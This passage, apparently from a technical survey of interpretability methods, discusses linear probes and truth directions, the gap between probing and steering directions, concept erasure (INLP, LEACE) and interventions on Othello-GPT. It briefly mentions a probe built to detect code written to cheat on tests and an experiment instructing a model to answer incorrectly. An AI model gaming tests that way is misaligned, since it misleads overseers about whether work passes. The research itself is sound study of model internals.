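The same geometry appears in practice when a probe is trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", and tested on negated ones. Let a be "the statement is true" and b "the statement contains *not*". Then a XOR b is "the named city is in the named country", whether or not the statement says so. On affirmative statements, a and a XOR b are always equal, so the probe may learn either.

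Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By layer 4 the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements, but from layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the direction that follows the pairing explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the direction that follows truth explained about 10%. Variance is proportional to the square of size, so s_a² − s_x² is negative and the formula predicts the inversion. At layer 12 each direction explained about 33%, which is where the formula predicts the crossover. By the middle layers the truth direction dominated and the probes transferred well.

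*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports similar numbers for one layer of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on them and 0.079 on negated ones. The mean-difference directions for the two kinds of statement had a cosine of −0.415. In the geometry above, this cosine equals (s_a² − s_x²)/(s_a² + s_x²), so the pairing direction was about 1.6 times as large as the truth direction. Truth was still readable, since a direction that combined both kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated ones.

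*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. This fits the geometry, since the sizes s_a and s_x are properties of the activations. A model needs the pairing to work out whether a negated statement is true, whereas "Alice XOR not" has no obvious purpose. Such an intermediate result can remain in the residual stream after the model has used it.

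A model may also carry information that its answers reflect only after further training. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether negated and unnegated statements were true. Probes decoded truth perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but several models that had only been pretrained gave answers that did not reflect it. Training them further to follow instructions fixed those answers.

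### Why training might produce unneeded XORs

Participants in the discussion of Marks's experiment proposed several explanations, and the shuffled-weight copy provides a test of each.

The simplest is chance: in a wide network, some direction will happen to track the XOR. Random ReLU units can indeed compute XORs, and Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved a stronger result for inputs with only a few active features. A wide enough random layer makes the AND of every pair of features readable with a small error. With features written as 0 or 1,

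a XOR b = a + b − 2·(a AND b),

so every pairwise XOR is readable too. Hänni and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation of Marks's result.

If random weights were enough, however, the XOR should also have been readable in the shuffled copy. The theorem might still apply to parts of the trained model. It assumes that the random layer receives clean signals for a and b, but shuffling every layer scrambles the attention steps that would bring those signals to the final token. Shuffling only the later layers would be a fairer test.

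Redundancy could make XORs easier to read from random computations. One participant passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. XORs of two entries were not readable when every entry was a separate feature, but they became readable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter vector. The result of Ghorbani and colleagues for random features suggests why. Reading products of two inputs takes roughly n² random units for n independent inputs, or about 17 million for 4,096 inputs. If the 4,096 entries are instead 64 features copied 64 times each, only about 4,096 units are needed, because a random unit's weights on the copies of one feature add up. If training stores features redundantly and shuffling destroys this redundancy, that could explain the control result. The participant was unsure whether transformers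 have enough redundancy for this.

Another proposal is interference. Suppose a model writes feature a along a direction v when b is false, but along a slightly different direction v + δ when b is true. With features written as 0 or 1 and u as the direction for b, the activation is

h = a·v + b·u + (a AND b)·δ.

If the shift δ is consistent and does not lie in the plane of v and u, a probe can read the AND from it and combine it with a and b to get the XOR. Such shifts could arise when the same attention heads carry both features, since each head has limited attention to distribute. If this account is right, XOR directions should be small, as Marks's principal components suggest. The account is compatible with the control if trained heads produce larger and more consistent shifts than random ones. Small models should also show some effect, but the isolated result in Pythia-70m is weak support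 for the account.

Marks reluctantly favored the explanation that models learn features that correlate with combinations of other features. It is useful for a model to compute "this is Michael Jordan" from a first and a last name, and a probe could use that feature to read the XOR of the two names. A model is unlikely to have such a feature for "Alice" and "not", but many learned features might each correlate slightly with the combination, and a probe could add them up. Shuffling the weights would remove those features. But near-perfect accuracy would require very many such features or very little noise, which Marks also found surprising.

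Another suggestion is that early layers act like a reservoir, the random part of an echo state network. Early layers have no information about which combinations later layers will need, so a model may compute many and leave most unused. The shuffled copy shows that an arbitrary reservoir is not enough, so training would have to shape the early layers to produce useful variety. The participant who proposed this predicted that the XORs would fade as a model approaches perfect prediction, or when training favors sparse activations, and that deleting them would harm the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. No one in the discussion reported testing these predictions.

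Shah also pointed out that an XOR with "not" might be useful, since negation reverses what a sentence means, but that would not explain "true XOR banana". Marks did not test whether changing the XOR direction changes the output, so the claim that the model does not need it rests on what the concept means to us. The control rules out the simplest version of chance, but redundancy, interference and correlated features all remain possible, and they could easily occur together.

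### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists had already found a similar mixing of variables in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behavior. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits Mattia Rigotti and colleagues with the term *mixed selectivity*, for neurons that respond to combinations of variables. The mixing has to be nonlinear to be of much use, because if every neuron's response is a weighted sum of a and b, a linear readout cannot compute a XOR b from any number of neurons.

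In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues analyzed neural recordings from monkeys performing a memory task. They estimated the dimensionality of the activity from the number of ways a linear classifier could divide the task conditions into two classes, the quantity in Cover's theorem. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys answered correctly and dropped when they made errors. Nonlinear mixing may therefore be useful to the brain overall, even if it never needs most of the combinations that mixing makes readable.

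Such mixing can arise without learning. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* found mixed selectivity in 99.9% of 1,000 units in a simulated network with fixed random connections. But *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) found that fixed random inputs only partly explain the mixing in real recordings. How common the mixing is also remains disputed. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited nonlinear mixing in both of the brain areas it compares.

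Silvia Bernardi and colleagues proposed a stricter measure in 2020, *cross-condition generalization*. They trained a linear decoder for a variable under some conditions and tested it under others. In the geometry above, we could train a decoder for a where b is false and test it where b is true. It succeeds only if s_a is larger than s_x, and a decoder for the XOR succeeds on the same test only if s_x is larger than s_a. At most one of them can pass, although both would pass an ordinary held-out test over all conditions.

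An XOR-like concept can also be this prominent in a brain because the task requires it. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same or different, which depends on the combination of both. A decoder for this decision worked on new pairs of numbers. The concept's prominence is less surprising here than that of an accidental XOR would be, but the decoder's success on new pairs still shows only how the activity is arranged.

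### The critique of decoding in neuroscience

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which researchers train linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person sees or does. Each measurement in a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas a probe has access to every activation.

In 2019, the philosophers and neuroscientists J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein criticized the many studies that took a classifier's ability to decode information from a brain region as strong evidence that the region represents it. They objected that a classifier may use information that the rest of the brain does not, or cannot, read out. Better evidence would connect the decoded activity to behavior. For example, if the brain uses the same information as the classifier, people might respond faster to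 stimuli that evoke activity farther from the classifier's boundary.

This objection still applies when measurements are more precise. *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes from the accuracy of truth probes that language models determine whether a statement is true in their early to middle layers, but that accuracy shows only that a classifier can separate true and false statements there. In the early layers that Poulis and colleagues examined, a probe that was nearly perfect on affirmative statements mostly tracked whether the city and country matched, and it failed on sentences containing "not".

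## Why the direction that reads a concept differs from the direction that changes behavior

A linear probe can give large weights to parts of an activation that contain no information about the concept, because those parts help it cancel noise. Its weight vector therefore does not reliably show where the concept appears in the activation or what would change the model's output.

### A two-number example

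Suppose an activation has two entries,

h = (s + n, n),

where s is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The noise n is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and does not depend on s. The second entry is pure noise, so knowing it alone does not help to predict s. The first entry contains the concept, but its sign matches s only 63% of the time.

Subtracting the second entry from the first removes the noise, since (s + n) − n = s. The best probe direction is therefore (1, −1), with 100% accuracy. It gives both entries equally large weights, although only the first depends on the concept. The noise averages out of the difference between the class means, which is (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0) and points 45 degrees away from the probe direction.

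Now suppose the model's output is the first entry. Setting the second entry to zero turns the probe's score into s + n and cuts its accuracy from 100% to 63%, but does not change the output.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes two sensors that both pick up a distracting signal, such as a heartbeat, while only one also picks up the brain signal of interest. The paper calls a decoder's weight vector a *filter* and the vector that describes how the signal shows up in the measurements a *pattern*. A surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

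### The discriminant and the mean difference

Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Along a direction w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·Δμ, and the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the ratio (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw) large. Setting its derivative to zero shows that Σw must be proportional to Δμ, so the best direction is

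w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

This is Fisher's *linear discriminant*. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data. In the two-number example, Σ has no inverse because the noise in the two entries is identical. Adding a little independent noise to each entry makes Σ invertible, and the formula then gives a direction close to (1, −1).

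By the same relation, multiplying a filter w by Σ converts it back into a pattern. For a yes-or-no concept, that pattern is the mean difference Δμ, which the reverse regression of Kutluozen and colleagues also estimates. Filter and pattern point the same way only if Δμ is an eigenvector of Σ, for example when the noise is equally strong in all directions, as in the XOR geometry.

An uninformative entry can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), the two entries have variances of 1.02 and 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The discriminant is then proportional to (1, 2). Its score correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first entry alone, so the large second weight helps even though the second entry has the same mean in both classes.

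Penalizing large weights helps only partly. When Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 sensors, the weights of an unpenalized probe had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and two kinds of penalty raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. The patterns the researchers calculated from the same probes all had correlations of at least 0.96.

The same thing happens inside neural networks. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) altered images in known ways, for example by printing a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and recorded how an image classifier's activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, the mean difference was closer to the true change than a linear classifier's weights were. The linear classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

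### The model's sensitivity is a third direction

Σ and Δμ, like a probe's score, do not depend on the later layers, but the gradient g does. Each entry of g is the rate at which the output changes with the corresponding entry of the activation, and in a nonlinear network g also varies with the input. Adding a small amount a of a unit vector w to the activation changes the output by about a·(g·w).

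The four models in the table all have the activation h = (s + n, n) but compute different outputs from it. Each push has length 2.

| Output | Gradient | Effect of a push along the mean difference | Effect of a push along the probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (1, 0) | +2 | +1.41 |
| h₂ | (0, 1) | 0 | −1.41 |
| h₁ + h₂ | (1, 1) | +2 | 0 |
| h₁ − h₂ | (1, −1) | +2 | +2.83 |

All four models have the same best probe and the same mean difference. Changing the concept from absent to present moves the activation by (2, 0), so the third column gives the effect of a real change in the concept. A push along the probe direction is misleading in two cases, because it changes the output h₂ even though h₂ does not depend on the concept, and it leaves h₁ + h₂ unchanged even though that output does depend on the concept. If the model subtracts the noise, as in the last row, the probe direction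 is the most effective direction to push.

The mean difference is less reliable in a real network than it is here, because it includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, pushing activations along the mean difference also changes whatever tracks length.

Training can change a network's sensitivity to a concept without making the concept unreadable. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender but whose score should not depend on gender. To the training objective they add a penalty that grows with the output's response to changes along a concept's direction. They trained an image model with this penalty on photographs of birds in which the background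 always matched the type of bird, so that either could predict the label. The model performed as well as possible even on the hardest combinations of bird and background. In most of their experiments, which also included language models, newly fitted linear probes could still decode the penalized concept.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists other cases where a concept is easy to read but hard to act on. In clinical triage, hazards could be decoded from a model's activations with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to use this information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the reverse for function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Some steered the model with over 90% accuracy but produced incoherent words when passed through the model's own output layer.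 A trained nonlinear probe closed this gap in five of the ten cases where the paper tried one, so part of the gap comes from the decoder.

### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared probing and steering along a whole range of directions,

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large it swamps Σ, and w_λ is the mean difference. Smaller values correct more strongly for the covariance. The natural unit for λ is τ, the average variance per entry within a class, because activations in some models are far larger than in others. The range does not quite reach the discriminant, since Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than entries.

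They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer a little before the middle, and two concepts.

- For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to the questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one.
- For sentiment, the probe had to separate positive from negative Yelp reviews. The steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after the phrase "Overall, the experience was".

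A strong enough push along almost any direction changes the model's output, so Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at strengths that produced the same side effect. They measured the side effect as the change in the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences.

Probing worked best near λ = τ in all six combinations of model and concept, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, at λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table shows the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect at the mean difference. The last column comes from a control that used matching texts for probing and steering. The texts differed in the main experiment. For example, the sentiment probe was fitted to the first 120 words of each review, but the model was steered on only the first 24.

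| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Relative steering effect at λ = τ | Same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

Gemma's apparent exception, the value of 1.30, arises mainly because the mean difference steered only a third as well with the matched texts. Even in this case, the best steering directions (3τ to 10τ) were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were (0.3τ to τ).

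They repeated the main comparison at ten depths in each model. The directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness in layer 4 of Llama, where steering along the mean difference had almost no effect. In four of the 59, the ranges of near-best directions for probing and steering overlapped.

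Still, the mean difference is not always the best steering direction. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference in the main experiment, but with matched texts this advantage remained only in Qwen. The gap between probing and steering also depends on the concept. For a third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question correctly, the best probe direction made Qwen and Gemma say "I don't know" about as often as the mean difference did.

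If only the part of a push along Δμ affects the output, the cosine between w_λ and Δμ multiplied by the permitted strength should predict the steering effect. This calculation explains most of the pattern, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 between the predicted and measured curves. Near the best probe, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46. Directions there had a somewhat smaller side effect, which allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but the extra strength did not make up for the poor alignment. For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so the output must also have been sensitive to some change perpendicular to Δμ.

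Gemma comes closest to the two-number example. Its mean-difference vector had an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but adding that vector to the activations still changed the model's output.

The study measured changes in log-probabilities, which can shift without changing the model's answer, and it tested truthfulness on only one dataset. It computed its directions from a formula, so the results apply only indirectly to probes trained with logistic regression.

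### Carrying a direction into another model

Probe directions and steering directions also need different treatment when a researcher moves them from one model to another. Suppose a matrix M approximately converts activations of model A into activations of model B, up to a constant, and a separately fitted matrix N converts them back. A steering direction δ is a change in A's activation, so the matching change in B is Mδ. A probe direction w instead turns an activation into a score. Since h_A ≈ N h_B apart from a constant, the score is

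w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B,

and the probe direction for B is Nᵀw.

Sadeghi and Becker fitted these matrices on neutral text and tested every ordered pair of their three models on both concepts, twelve cases in all. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own mean difference, and this share was lower than the probe's in eleven of the twelve cases.

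Probes and steering directions need different conversion rules. Probes converted for Gemma with M, the rule for steering directions, kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC. Gemma's mean difference had almost no steering effect on the other two models when converted with Nᵀ, the rule for probes. When converted with M, it steered them 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did.

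The evidence that probes transfer better than steering directions is weaker. An AUROC close to 1 hardly falls even when a probe loses much of its power to separate the classes. On a scale without this ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79% of that power and transferred better than the steering directions in nine of the twelve cases. The matrices also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. By the researchers' preset criteria, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive.

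### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

A probe direction can affect the output as a whole even if most of its largest components do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separately trained model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions. If feature i has direction d_i and activation f_i on a given input, then h ≈ Σ f_i d_i, up to a constant, and the probe's score is approximately

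w·h ≈ Σ f_i (w·d_i).

They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B factual statements and instructed it to reply "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe was a truth direction at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the SAE's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, |w·d_i|, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to f_i.

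The rankings had little in common. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 with the largest gradients. This is still more than chance would give, which is fewer than one.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features by subtracting f_i d_i from the activation. The largest effect came from removing 54 features that were high in both rankings, which changed 27% of the answers. Removing groups of the same size that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was smaller in other tests. When the rankings came from one half of the statements and the answers from the other, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

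The next table compares groups of 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute most to the probe's score, given their activations | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

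Removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length but changed half as many answers as removing the features high in both rankings, which took away only 5.7%. So the size of the intervention does not explain the difference in how many answers changed.

The features with the largest gradients also did poorly. Removing feature i changes the output by approximately −f_i times its gradient, where f_i is the feature's activation, so a feature that is rarely active has little effect even if its gradient is large. Ranking by the absolute size of the gradient also mixes features that favor "True" with features that favor "False", and their effects can cancel.

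The top row of the table limits the study's case against probes. Tiwari and colleagues chose those features using only the probe and the features' activations, without information about the model's output, and removing them changed the most answers. Removing the entire probe direction changed 18.1% of answers. The probe direction was therefore causal, but it would have been a mistake to judge its components by their weights alone. Multiplying a filter by Σ corrects a similar mistake, because it also accounts for how the activations vary.

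Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings changed the model's answers on 86 of 800 statements from "True" to "False", and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which left few "False" answers to change. But the rates also differ, since 12% of the "True" answers changed and only 4% of the "False" ones did. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so removing the features did not make the model more honest. These results show that the features push the model toward answering "True", but not that it uses them to work out whether a statement is true.

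The SAE's reconstructions are imperfect, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the original activations, and ablating features cannot test whatever the reconstructions leave out. For a second probe, which used Qwen3-8B's activations to detect code written to cheat on tests, the reconstructions kept only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing the features most aligned with this probe changed about a third of its predictions on reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones, so Tiwari and colleagues drew no causal conclusions from that case.

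They also rejected a logistic-regression probe for the main experiment. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above regardless of the penalty on large weights, but only about 4 of its 30 most heavily weighted features were the same with no penalty as with the strongest one. Two probes with almost the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in which features appear to matter.

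## Testing use by changing the activations

A researcher can test whether a network uses a concept by erasing the concept from the activations, pushing them in a chosen direction (steering), or replacing part of them with activations from another input (patching). These edits rarely change only the concept, so each needs its own controls.

### Erasing a concept one probe at a time

*Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) erases a concept by training one probe after another. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used it on the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*.

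1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's null space, which removes every direction that affects its scores.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the projected activations to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts words.

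If the model uses the concept, removing it from the activations should make the model's predictions worse. But removing almost anything can do that, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. The table shows their results for BERT's last layer, in percent. The unmodified model got 94% of words right when the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
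|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing phrase-boundary information from the activations does not hurt word prediction. Grammatical role has the least accurate probe, yet removing it hurts word prediction the most. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage to word prediction is −0.09, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.87).

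The large effects are harder to interpret. The damage was always greater when more directions were removed, and the number removed ranged from 738 down to 22. BERT's activations have only 768 entries, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much harm as removing grammatical role. If we count only the damage beyond the random control, the 45-tag part of speech comes first with 44 points and grammatical role drops to 5. The correlation with probe accuracy then rises to 0.58, but six properties are too few to distinguish that from zero either.

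As a further control, Elazar and colleagues appended the correct labels to the projected activations and retrained the output layer. Word accuracy returned to at least 92% for five properties but only to 74% for grammatical role, so INLP had removed other useful information along with grammatical role.

The phrase-boundary result does not have this problem, because INLP removed few directions there. But it covers only the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries earlier, in which case erasing them at the last layer would come too late to affect its predictions.

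### Erasing only what a linear probe can read

INLP removes so much because a probe's direction is a poor guide to where a concept appears in the activation. In the earlier example h = (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is noise, the first probe has the direction (1, −1). Projecting it out leaves both entries equal to s/2 + n. A second probe can still guess s correctly from these entries 57% of the time. Removing the second probe's direction as well leaves (0, 0), so the noise is removed along with the concept.

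*LEACE* (2023), which introduces least-squares concept erasure, proves that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Erasing a concept in this sense therefore only requires removing the differences between the class averages. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss such as the one logistic regression minimizes, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class average. If all the classes have the same average, always giving the prediction for that average does at least as well.

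Erasure therefore only has to make the averages equal. For a yes-or-no concept with mean difference Δμ, discriminant w = Σ⁻¹Δμ and overall average activation μ, the LEACE formula reduces to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δμ)] Δμ.

LEACE estimates the concept with the best probe direction and subtracts that estimate along the mean difference, Δμ. Of all the transformations made of a matrix and a constant that equalize the class averages, it makes the smallest mean squared change to the activations. In the example, it turns h = (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is noise, into r(h) = (n, n). If the model's output is the first entry, the output changes from s + n to n, so it loses only the concept. A simpler method, *mean projection*, deletes everything along Δμ and gives (0, n), which removes the noise from the output as well.

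Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. The table gives word accuracy in percent after each kind of removal. Accuracy before removal was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
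| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so this run of INLP gives no evidence that BERT uses them. LEACE had to remove at most 45 directions, compared with up to 779 for INLP. LEACE did more damage than its random control for all three properties, but the drops were only 4 to 23 points. BERT does seem to use this information, though much less than the original figures suggested. Erasing the 12-tag part of speech with LEACE caused a drop of 68 points on determiners such as "the" and 60 on conjunctions, but no drop on nouns or verbs.

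*LEACE* also reports erasing part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, although probes decode part of speech best in earlier layers.

Erasing a concept at one layer may not be enough, since later layers can compute it again from other tokens. *Concept scrubbing* applies LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA-30B raised its prediction loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. In two of the Pythia models, the loss rose above 3 bits per byte, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. Losing part of speech should not make a model that bad, so some of the increase probably came from giving later layers activations unlike those in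 training.

A linear score can help detect a concept even when its average is the same with and without the concept. Suppose a score is always 0 when the concept is absent. When the concept is present, the score is +1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but the score ranks an example with the concept above one without it 90% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC in general.

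A concept can also survive linear erasure in a nonlinear form. Suppose the concept is whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and an activation stores the two values in separate entries but has no entry for whether their signs match. The average activation is then the same whether or not the signs match, so LEACE changes nothing, but the next MLP can still compute the concept from the two entries. An unchanged output after linear erasure therefore does not rule out that the model uses the concept.

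### Why an edit must be complete and selective

If an edit leaves traces of the concept behind, an unchanged output may mean that the model used the traces. If it also alters other information, a changed output may have nothing to do with the concept. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the two requirements *completeness* and *selectivity*. (This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.)

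Canby and colleagues tested BERT on sentences such as "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The edits targeted the subject's grammatical number. To check the edits, they trained separate *validation probes* on other data, one for the subject's number and one for the number of the noun nearer the verb.

For an edit that switches the subject from singular to plural, completeness is the probability that the validation probe then gives to "plural". For an edit that erases a concept with k possible values, it is

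1 − (k/(k−1)) · TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal probabilities for all values. If the probe still says "singular" with 80% confidence, TV is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the edit moves the probe for the other noun, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | What it does to the subject's number | Completeness | Selectivity |
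|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases it | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | erases it | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | switches it, using INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | switches it, using the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |

These scores are for BERT's last layer, with each method at its best setting. AlterRep also had the clearest effect on behavior. At most strengths, it made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time. We would expect this if BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb. In layers 1 to 9, however, the edits based on nonlinear probes balanced completeness and selectivity better than AlterRep did.

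INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, so the gap between them must come from how each method uses them. Canby and colleagues point out that switching a noun's number has a counterpart in language, because "boy" can become "boys". Every English noun has a number, so an activation with the number erased corresponds to no real sentence, and the validation probes were never trained on anything like it. The low completeness of erasure may therefore partly reflect how the probes respond to unfamiliar activations.

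*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer switching method on Llama-3-8B, and a better overall balance than competing methods on all but one set of tests. But both scores come from probes, so they can't reflect information that the model uses but the probes don't detect.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known case where probes and interventions agree is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of the squares played. The model never received the board or the rules, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01%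 of the time.

Linear probes for whether each square was black, white or empty had error rates of at least 20% in every layer of the trained model, compared with about 27% on an untrained copy. Nonlinear probes got the error down to 1.7% on the trained model but only to about 25% on the untrained one.

To test use, Li and colleagues edited the activation at the latest move until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc's color flipped. They repeated the edit at each later layer. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the edited board, and counted the wrong and missing moves. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. A damaged model would not produce exactly the moves that flipping a particular disc makes legal. The edits also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06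 errors.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. They labeled discs "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white", and linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so color is the XOR of ownership and turn. The untrained control is of little use here because it scored at most 37%, well below the 62% from guessing the most likely state of each square.

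Their edit was also simpler. They added the probe direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and emptying a square left 0.02. The edit worked here, although the comparison of probing and steering showed that a probe direction is not always a good one to push along.

Editing only one layer was less effective. In one case, Li and colleagues flipped a disc after the fifth layer and the next layer flipped it back. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that the model builds the board gradually and uses it along the way, so controlling the board may require edits at several layers even though it can be read from one.

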